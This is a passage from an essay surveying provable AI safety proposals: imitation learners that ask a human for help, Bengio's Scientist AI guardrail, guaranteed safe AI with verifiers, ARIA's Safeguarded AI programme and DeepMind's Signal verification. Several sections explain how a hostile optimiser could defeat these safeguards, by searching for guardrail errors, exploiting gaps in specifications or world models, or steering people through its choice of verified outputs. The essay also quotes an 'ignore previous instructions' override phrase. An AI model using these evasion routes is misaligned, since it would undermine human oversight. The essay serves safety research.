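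A regret bound also limits only the total loss. A regret of 1,000 over a million rounds allows 1,000 complete failures if the agent does well the rest of the time. That is acceptable when playing slot machines, but not when one failure could be fatal.

### Asking a human when the hypotheses disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a learner for environments where mistakes can be permanent. The learner imitates a person and asks that person what to do whenever its leading hypotheses disagree. Earlier proofs about imitation assumed that the environment restarts, so mistakes had no lasting effects.

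The learner keeps many hypotheses about how the person chooses actions, and weights each one by how well it has predicted the person's choices so far. The learner performs each action with the lowest probability that any leading hypothesis gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the learner asks the person.

Suppose the learner handles complaints, and two hypotheses are leading. Under the true one, the person gives a refund 70% of the time, apologises 30% of the time and never deletes the customer's account. Under the other, which is hostile, the figures are 60%, 10% and 30%. The learner gives a refund 60% of the time, apologises 10% of the time and asks the person the remaining 30% of the time. The account is never deleted, because deletion has zero probability under the true hypothesis and the person wouldn't choose it when asked.

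This helps against the programs in Christiano's universal prior argument, which predict accurately for years and then distort one important prediction. A learner that followed its best hypothesis, or an average of them, might act on the distortion. Under this rule, a hostile hypothesis can't make an action more likely than the true hypothesis allows, except by making the learner ask the person a question. The person's answer then counts against any hypothesis that predicted something else. The rule also blocks the loophole that Cohen and Hutter described in 2024, in which an agent takes a strange action because an uncertain predictor gives that action a 1% chance.

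The protection lasts only while the true hypothesis is among the leading ones. A hypothesis counts as leading if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. Cohen and colleagues proved that the true one stays in this group forever with a probability of at least

1 − α/w

where w is its weight at the start. If w is one in a million and α is one in a billion, that is 99.9%. They also proved that the probability of asking tends to zero over time, so the learner doesn't achieve safety just by leaving every decision to the person.

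In a toy example, the learner imitates a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation has four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and the learner considers 531,441 hypotheses about the agent's habits. A client quits if the recommendations clearly stop matching what that client wants. Each run lasted 32,768 time steps, about 12,000 of which called for a recommendation. The learner asked the agent an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit in any of the 20 runs.

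### Why the cost and the missing hypothesis matter

The proven numbers are far worse than those in the toy example. The theorem limits the sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities to

number of actions × (24/w + 12)/α³

The toy example has 17 actions and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. If all the hypotheses start with equal weight, the limit is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too large to help estimate how many questions to expect. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on w a weakness and don't know whether a better bound is possible. They suggest letting the person act alone at first, which usually raises the weight of the true hypothesis quickly.

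The guarantee for unlikely events is similarly weak. In the complaints example, the learner gives refunds 60% of the time by itself and another 21% after asking, or 81% in total, compared with the person's 70%. Such distortions can multiply over many steps. The theorem implies that an event the person would almost never cause is also unlikely under the learner, but with the toy example's numbers, the bound stays above 100% unless the person's probability has more than 10 quadrillion zeros after the decimal point. The protection is clear only for events the person would never cause.

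The other objection is that the true hypothesis may not be on the list. Nobody can write down a program that behaves exactly like a particular person, and Cohen and colleagues accept that in many settings it isn't feasible to assume the list includes the truth. They hope a close approximation would be enough, but they haven't proved it. If every leading hypothesis wrongly predicts that the person would delete an account, the learner may delete it without asking. Choosing α is also difficult because it should be well below w, which developers don't know.

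Even if all this worked, the learner would only do what the person would have done. It might act faster or more cheaply, but it wouldn't find plans that people can't. A quantiliser could use the learner as its trusted distribution and sample from the best fraction q of its actions, but this would loosen the bound by a factor of 1/q.

### A predictor with a veto

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build a very capable AI that has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed this "Scientist AI" and suggested using it as a guardrail. When another AI proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause harm and blocks it if the probability is too high.

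In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) made a formal case that such a predictor would be safe. Its training data would record verified measurements as facts, but most text only as claims that somebody made. For example, the data would state that the Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the Earth is always accelerating upwards. The predictor would then have to explain why people say such things, and estimate separately whether they are true. Bengio and colleagues hope this will stop it from adopting the goals of the people whose writing it learns from.

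The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities that follows from a starting belief and the data. Training must never reward the predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. The predictor then can't learn to prefer forecasts that cause bank runs, though it can learn to predict that a forecast would cause one.

The guardrail compares the odds of a specified harm if the system releases an answer with the odds if it releases nothing. It blocks the answer if the natural logarithm of the odds rises by a set amount or more. With a threshold of 0.5, an answer can multiply a small risk by up to about 1.6. An answer that raised the risk from one in a million to one in 100,000 would raise the logarithm by 2.3, so the guardrail would block it.

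Many small increases can still add up. If 100 answers each add 0.1 and their effects combine, a risk of one in a million becomes about 2%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this, and separately assume that the guardrail would keep the total risk acceptable if the predictor were perfect.

### How small is the chance of a dangerous predictor?

The main theorem is about predictors that are still imperfect. It groups them into bands with similar training loss and states that

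chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the parameters are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release from Bengio's non-profit LawZero, calls the chance "extremely small" under clearly stated conditions. But the theorem doesn't establish that R or C is small. Its proof takes a few lines once you assume that C exists, and Bengio and colleagues say nobody can compute either number in practice. Tests could show that a claimed value of R is too low, but tests alone couldn't confirm that value.

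The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In one example, a chatbot gradually harms the mental health of 100 users, which requires the guardrail to misjudge 100 important replies to each user. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper offers this only as an illustration, and its theorem doesn't assume independence.

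Trained networks fit the assumption of independent errors poorly, though, because one mistaken rule can cause thousands of errors. KataGo misjudged the same kind of ring in many games. A guardrail that had learned to rate a certain tone as harmless could misjudge all 10,000 replies. The case that C is small is stronger, since the training doesn't reward harm. But KataGo and the image classifiers developed their flaws even though training didn't reward them for being exploitable.

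The safety case doesn't cover hostile prompts, deliberate misuse or the safety of larger agents that use the predictor, which include some of the most important threats for security. Bengio and colleagues expect some resistance to hostile prompts, because the system would treat "ignore previous instructions" as something a person wrote and not as an order. They agree that a learned optimiser inside the network remains a concern, but argue that it would either show up in the explanations the system has to give or require coordinated errors of a kind they expect to be rare.

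An agent can also search for the guardrail's mistakes by proposing one harmful plan after another until the guardrail approves one. Limiting the number of attempts would help, for the same reason that a quantiliser is safer than a maximiser.

### Does Scientist AI avoid gradient descent?

Scientist AI changes the training objective but still trains neural networks by gradient descent. The 2026 paper's definition of the training process includes the randomness of stochastic gradient descent. If the safety case is right, the strong claim that gradient descent can't produce a secure optimiser is false, at least for a predictor facing internal threats.

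The project has money and a detailed plan, but no published system that meets the paper's requirements. Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025, and TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reported that it had $30 million in funding and over a dozen researchers. Canada and Germany have since committed C$300 million, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. The money will pay for more researchers, a Berlin office and computing infrastructure in Canada.

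Bengio thinks a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, so LawZero will need a lot of computing power. The design also rules out starting from an existing language model, because that model would already have learned to imitate people. Bengio and colleagues suggest that experiments with such models could still provide some evidence. They have written the conditions that an algorithm for sorting the training data into facts and claims has to meet, but not yet the algorithm itself.

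### What a trained approximation can lose

All four proposals require an object that developers can compute only in simple cases, such as an exact distribution of human actions or a Bayesian posterior over every hypothesis. For a powerful system, developers would probably train a neural network to approximate it. The proof would then apply to the ideal version, but not necessarily to the network.

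The gap can be large even when the approximation looks excellent. Suppose a person would never take a certain disastrous action, and a network trained to imitate that person takes it once in a million tries. This raises the network's average loss by only about 0.000001 over a perfect imitation, which gives gradient descent almost no signal to correct the error. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 would never take the action if it used the person as its trusted distribution, but it could take it once in 10,000 tries if it used the network. The factor of 100 is still correct, but it multiplies the network's risk instead of the person's.

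Asking for help has a similar problem. Developers could replace the list of hypotheses with several trained networks and have the system ask a person whenever the networks disagree. Cohen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a similar method made an imitator more robust. But the proof requires one of the hypotheses to be true, and several networks can all be wrong in the same way, as in Frei and colleagues' clustered data. The networks would then agree on the wrong answer, and the system would not ask for help.

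Kosoy and Pathak's algorithm avoids the gap because a computer can run it almost exactly as written. This is possible only because the problem is so simple, and their hardness results suggest that richer problems will often require approximations. Developers could also leave the learner unproven and check its plans against a verified model of the world, but they would then need to prove that the model and the checker are correct.

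Bengio and colleagues come closest to addressing the gap directly, because their theorem covers the predictors that training produces as well as the ideal one. But the theorem assumes a limit on how strongly training favours dangerous predictors, and its critics doubt that gradient descent respects this limit.

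## Can a proof outside the system replace security inside it?

Guarantees about a learner tend to weaken once a trained network replaces the ideal version. Instead of relying on such guarantees, developers could train the learner however they like, assume that it may be hostile, and accept only outputs that come with a proof of safety. They could then keep using gradient descent, and the opacity that worried Soares would matter much less.

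### Why checking can be easier than finding

Suppose someone removes two opposite corners of a chessboard and asks you to cover the other 62 squares with 31 dominoes. You could try arrangements for years, but none can work. Every domino covers one black square and one white one, and opposite corners have the same colour, so the board now has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. This proof may take a while to think of, but anyone can check it in a minute, and it covers every arrangement, including those an ingenious opponent would try.

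Computers can check proofs written in a formal language such as Lean, because each line has to follow from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. One rule might let you write "Q" if you have already written "P" and "if P then Q". The checker only compares symbols. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) notes that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for a checker, so people can verify it without understanding the proof or the system that found it.

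Finding the proof can take an enormous search. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean, performed at silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Bertolli, Zahavy and colleagues (2025) report that it solved 38.6% of a set of Olympiad number theory problems with two minutes of computing per problem on one of Google's AI chips. With 50 days per problem and extra training aimed at each one, it solved 70.3%. The same simple checker can verify the proofs in both cases, although the second used 36,000 times as much computation.

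More search helps an optimiser exploit errors in a learned objective, or in a learned guardrail such as Bengio's Scientist AI. A correct proof checker has no such errors, because a false statement has no valid proof. A hostile system could still look for a bug in the checker, which is a good reason to keep it small.

The price is that the checker also rejects safe outputs for which nobody has found a proof.

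### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Before a computer can check a proof that a system is safe, someone has to define "safe" mathematically. Dalrymple and colleagues call their approach "guaranteed safe AI" and divide it into three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks that the system, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model.

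The guarantee can be an outright proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure. Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each part by how much safety they would provide. World models range from a trained black-box simulator to a model derived from the laws of physics. Verifiers range from informal testing to proofs short enough for people to read, and Dalrymple and colleagues consider the guarantee strong only at the top three of the eleven levels.

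Unlike an ordinary objective, the specification must be one that the system can satisfy completely. Dalrymple and colleagues require this to reduce the pressure that optimisation puts on the specification. An agent told to make as much money as possible can always gain by searching further, whereas an agent told to keep a temperature below 80 degrees has nothing more to gain once it has done so.

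They also argue that the world may be easier to understand than the system acting in it. The rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody can write down everything a strong chess program has learned. If this is true elsewhere, proving things about a network's effects could be easier than explaining its internal workings.

### How a proof could cover a power grid

Power grids are one case researchers are working on. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes a project to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries in Britain with AI. Grid companies haven't adopted this kind of AI because it lacks safety guarantees, and the project aims to supply specifications and test problems.

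A much simpler grid shows how the parts fit together. Suppose a neural network controls a large battery whose job is to keep the grid's frequency near 50 hertz. Let x be how far the frequency is from 50, u the network's correction and w a disturbance, such as many people switching on kettles. The world model is

next x = x + u + w, where w is always between −0.1 and 0.1

It only limits the size of the disturbances and doesn't predict them, so the proof has to work for every sequence of disturbances within that limit, much as an infra-Bayesian agent plans for every distribution in a set.

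The specification is that x always stays between −0.5 and 0.5. Checking every possible future directly would be infeasible, so the proof uses a narrower band, from −0.4 to 0.4. If x is in this band, the network's correction always keeps the next x in it too. So once x is in the band, it stays there forever.

The verifier can divide the band into 80 slices and use interval arithmetic to bound the network's correction in each. Suppose that for x between 0.39 and 0.40, the correction is between −0.25 and −0.15. The next x is then at least 0.39 − 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.04 and at most 0.40 − 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.35, which is inside the band. If all 80 slices pass, the network meets the specification, and nobody needs to know how it works or why it was trained that way. An untrusted AI could propose the band, because a bad choice would fail the check.

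Now suppose a power station fails and w is 0.3. From x = 0.40, the next x could be 0.55, which breaks the limit. The proof is valid, but it assumed that w couldn't reach 0.3.

### Guard the machine or build a different one?

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that mathematical proof is the only way to build AGI that people can be certain of controlling. They reason that no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. They propose building on proof-carrying code, an idea from the 1990s in which a program comes with a proof that running it will meet stated conditions. Computer chips would run only programs that have such a proof.

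They would extend this to other machines. If terrorists used AI to design a virus, for example, the DNA synthesiser would not make it without a proof of safety, and the drones meant to spread it would not fly. Nuclear weapons and laboratories that handle dangerous germs would get this protection first, followed by AI chips and the factories that make them.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems people deploy generally won't be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. In their plan, neural networks would discover algorithms, and AI would then rewrite those algorithms as ordinary code with proofs. This plan is more demanding than guaranteed safe AI, which allows the network to stay in place. Tegmark and Omohundro also helped write the 2024 paper, which is more cautious and recommends a portfolio of methods.

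Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and another of its authors, puts more weight on how people build the system. In *AI*, a talk to safety researchers, Russell (2024) compares today's approach to trying to make the contents of an alien spaceship safe after it has landed on Earth. He prefers "well-founded AI", which engineers would build as they build an aeroplane, from parts they understand, combined in ways they understand. The parts might be probabilistic programs, which are models written as readable code that includes random events. Russell (2023) explains in slides that engineers would then derive the properties of the whole agent from its components and how they fit together.

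Well-founded AI is the closest of these ideas to what MIRI wanted, because it would replace the opaque optimiser instead of guarding it. But it has the same weakness as the others. Well-understood parts make a proof easier to find, but they don't ensure that the system has the property we want to prove, as Sofer and colleagues' attacks showed.

Russell also suggests a restricted machine that he calls a formal oracle. Its only job would be to choose which mathematically correct step to take next in solving a problem or proving a theorem. He thinks it would be reasonably easy to prove safe and still very valuable, which would give people an option between shutting down AI and accepting the risk.

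### What happened to Safeguarded AI

The largest attempt to put guaranteed safe AI into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. David Dalrymple directed it at first. According to t3n's *„Nicht in den Abgrund hineinfahren“*, Yoshua Bengio joined as scientific director in August 2024, when the aim was to build a "gatekeeper" AI, then purely hypothetical, that would check whether other AI agents were safe to use in areas such as transport and energy.

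ARIA funded 22 theory projects, including one led by Vanessa Kosoy, to define languages for world models, specifications and proof certificates. Nine more teams worked on applications. ARIA also set aside £18 million for one organisation to develop the machine learning. Full proposals were due by 1 October 2025, for work lasting until the end of 2027 (ARIA, 2025).

ARIA cancelled that part within weeks. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the abilities he wanted to fund would probably arrive anyway. Paying a dedicated team to develop them therefore seemed much less worthwhile, and he thought ARIA would more likely than not select nobody. ARIA redirected the money to the programme's software tools.

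A second change affected the programme's original purpose. ARIA had planned to fund AI for physical systems such as energy networks, partly to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chatbot. It made cybersecurity the priority instead, and dropped the next stage of the earlier work because, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available".

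In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Nora Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Ammann had helped to run the programme from the start and was by then its director, with Dalrymple as an adviser. The new plan is to use AI to write verified software for critical systems, so that those systems can withstand attacks by other AI. This is useful, but it protects the targets of a dangerous optimiser and doesn't put the optimiser behind a filter.

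The programme has produced more groundwork than finished systems. A team working on medicine supply chains interviewed over 80 professionals, built mathematical models of their processes and identified where AI would help most. As of early December 2026, ARIA was accepting proposals for verified security software. The work would run in eight-week sprints, and a separate team would attack each result. ARIA had not yet announced the winners of its previous cybersecurity call.

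### Six and a half million lines of proof

Software verification has moved faster. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that AI agents had verified central parts of the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. The system, AlphaProof Code, took four weeks. An older landmark, the verified compiler CompCert, took six years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*.

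The project had all three parts of guaranteed safe AI. Agents first described in Lean how an Arm processor's instructions, memory and system calls behave, and this was most of the world model. People and AI models turned Signal's security goals into specifications, and experts reviewed every one. Agents then wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean reasoning about the protocol and 5.3 million lines showing that each instruction of the compiled program does what it should. They checked the compiled program instead of its source code, so a compiler mistake couldn't go undetected.

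The agents flagged about 1% of the code for people to review again. They found no new vulnerabilities in the parts they analysed. As a test, the researchers put back two bugs that Signal had fixed. Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años* reports that the system produced a machine-checked proof that each altered version was insecure.

According to Libnanews' *Signal*, people have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the machine. The proof, which a computer can check, is about 250 times as long, at roughly 6.5 million lines. The guarantee doesn't cover the whole app, and it assumes that the low-level cryptography works. DeepMind also had a head start. Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026) notes that Signal had already verified smaller portions as part of Signal Shot, a public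 project launched in April 2026. Google hasn't disclosed the cost, so it's unclear how many other programs could be verified this way.

Smaller projects report similar gains. According to slides from Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, verifying a tool that stops programs in the Move language from misusing references to data took 27 working days with AI, compared with an estimated five to six months without. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes using AI agents to help verify cryptographic code for real products.

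Some evidence suggests that verified software resists attack. According to Ammann, verified components in an earlier American defence programme withstood sustained attempts to break into real systems, including a manned helicopter. KataGo's defences did far worse when researchers attacked them. But attackers can still target parts of a system that the proof doesn't cover. Symbolic Software (2026), one side in a dispute over bugs in cryptographic libraries, lists a flaw that the other side located in "an unverified wrapper" around verified code.

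Software is also close to the best case for this method. A processor follows published rules, so an accurate world model is possible, and "nobody without the key can read the message" is a fairly clear goal. Few of the plans people might ask a powerful AI to make have these advantages.

### The proof covers the model, not the world

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe AGI is feasible. He points out that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that existing physics is extremely accurate in the conditions where AI systems operate, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions.

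Ignorance of more ordinary facts is a bigger problem. Even someone with perfect knowledge of physics couldn't tell whether a new molecule is poisonous, because that depends on facts about human cells that people have to discover by observation. Crowds and markets are even harder to model.

Part of the answer is to make the model conservative, so that it allows for more than is likely to happen. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest representing people by a set of things they might do, and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. The grid model treats disturbances the same way, but a proof soon becomes hard to get as the allowed disturbances grow. If the model allowed disturbances of up to 0.6, no controller could pass, because even one that returned x exactly to zero each time couldn't prevent a jump to 0.6.

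Another reply is to monitor the system while it runs. If observations stop matching the world model, a simpler backup controller takes over and brings the system to a safe state. The monitor has to act early, since in the grid example a single disturbance of 0.3 can break the limit before anything can respond.

Developers can also approve a system for a limited time. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, the guarantee over n steps holds with a probability of at least

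(1 − ε)ⁿ

With one step a second and ε at one in a million, that is 92% for a day but only 7% for a month, so frequent renewal helps a great deal. However, this calculation assumes that the model's errors happen by chance. If a hostile system chooses the actions, it can steer towards situations where the model is wrong, and an estimate of ε from ordinary operation would be far too low.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI could carry out a complicated takeover plan only if the world were predictable enough to make the plan reliable. In that case, they think, people should be able to build an accurate model as well. This doesn't quite follow, because the AI needs to predict the results of only one plan of its own choosing, while the verifier needs a model good enough for every plan it might receive. The AI's knowledge could also be stored in a network that nobody can interpret.

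### The specification can be satisfied and still defeated

Suppose you ask for a program that sorts lists, and specify only that its output must be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a computer can prove that it does. You also need to specify that the output contains the same items as the input.

Programmers have a complete specification for sorting, but none exists for "don't harm anyone". Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about what counts as harm and that measurable substitutes for it are subject to Goodhart's law. They also acknowledge that a specification may therefore have to be very accurate when the system is a strong optimiser.

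The grid controller's specification covers only frequency. If the AI also controlled which customers had power, it could stop a fall in frequency by cutting off a hospital, and its proof would still be valid. If the engineers added a rule against disconnecting anyone, the AI might instead drain everyone's electric cars overnight. Yudkowsky's dialogue calls this approach ordinary paranoia, and it fails because each new rule blocks only a failure the engineers have already thought of.

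Making the specification fully satisfiable helps with an optimiser whose only aim is to meet it, because that optimiser can stop once it finds a valid plan. A hostile optimiser would keep searching for the valid plan that best served its own aims.

The most practical reply is to keep the task narrow. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that it's easy to specify that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials. Engineers can specify that a self-driving car must not hit anything, even though they can't define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. Ammann's plan includes limits on how much the system may raise the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with doing nothing. These limits would catch side effects, but only if someone had defined the harm.

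Russell would also ask for less than a proof of safety, since he considers "safe" too general to define. He wants developers to prove that their systems won't cross certain red lines, such as copying themselves without permission, breaking into other computers or advising terrorists on biological weapons. The first two seem possible to define in terms of what a computer does, but the third depends on what a text would help somebody do, which is nearly as hard to formalise as harm.

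### Can a true answer still do damage?

An optimiser that can output only proven statements can still influence people by choosing which ones they get. Russell argues that a formal oracle can't lie or try to manipulate anyone, because it can produce only true consequences of what people have given it. His argument is right about each statement but doesn't cover the choice among them. If 1,000 plans all pass the verifier, choosing one conveys about 10 bits of information, and a system that makes many such choices could have a large influence on events.

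People can reduce this influence by asking narrower questions. If they want to know whether a given program has a given property, they can run the proof through the checker and look only at the verdict. They can't do that when they want the AI to supply a new design or plan, because they will use the output itself.

It would be worse if the AI could influence the specification. An AI that wrote the specification could leave a gap in it and later submit a plan that used the gap. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to propose and criticise specifications, which is tempting because there is so much work to do. Swarat Chaudhuri, who worked on the Signal proof, has warned against a world in which AI sets both the goals and the proofs. At Signal, people reviewed every specification, which was possible because there were only thousands of lines to read.

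### Where the security problem goes

Ammann expects that as AI gets better at finding proofs, trust will concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them. This works very well for Signal because experts can publish, debate and correct 26,000 lines. To defeat the proof, an attacker has to find a mistake in those lines, in the checker or in something the proof left out, whereas a flaw in a trained network could be anywhere among billions of parameters.

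The trade gets worse as tasks become more open-ended, because people can no longer write the world model by hand. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that machine learning may have to produce the model for systems such as the economy. They suggest having AI write it as readable code that experts can audit, or keeping many candidate models and taking their disagreements into account. The second method protects people only if at least one candidate is right about the plan in question.

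If the world model is instead a neural network trained by gradient descent, the network must also be secure against powerful optimisers, which is the original problem. An optimiser can search for a plan whose effects the network mispredicts, then attach a valid proof that the plan is safe according to the network.
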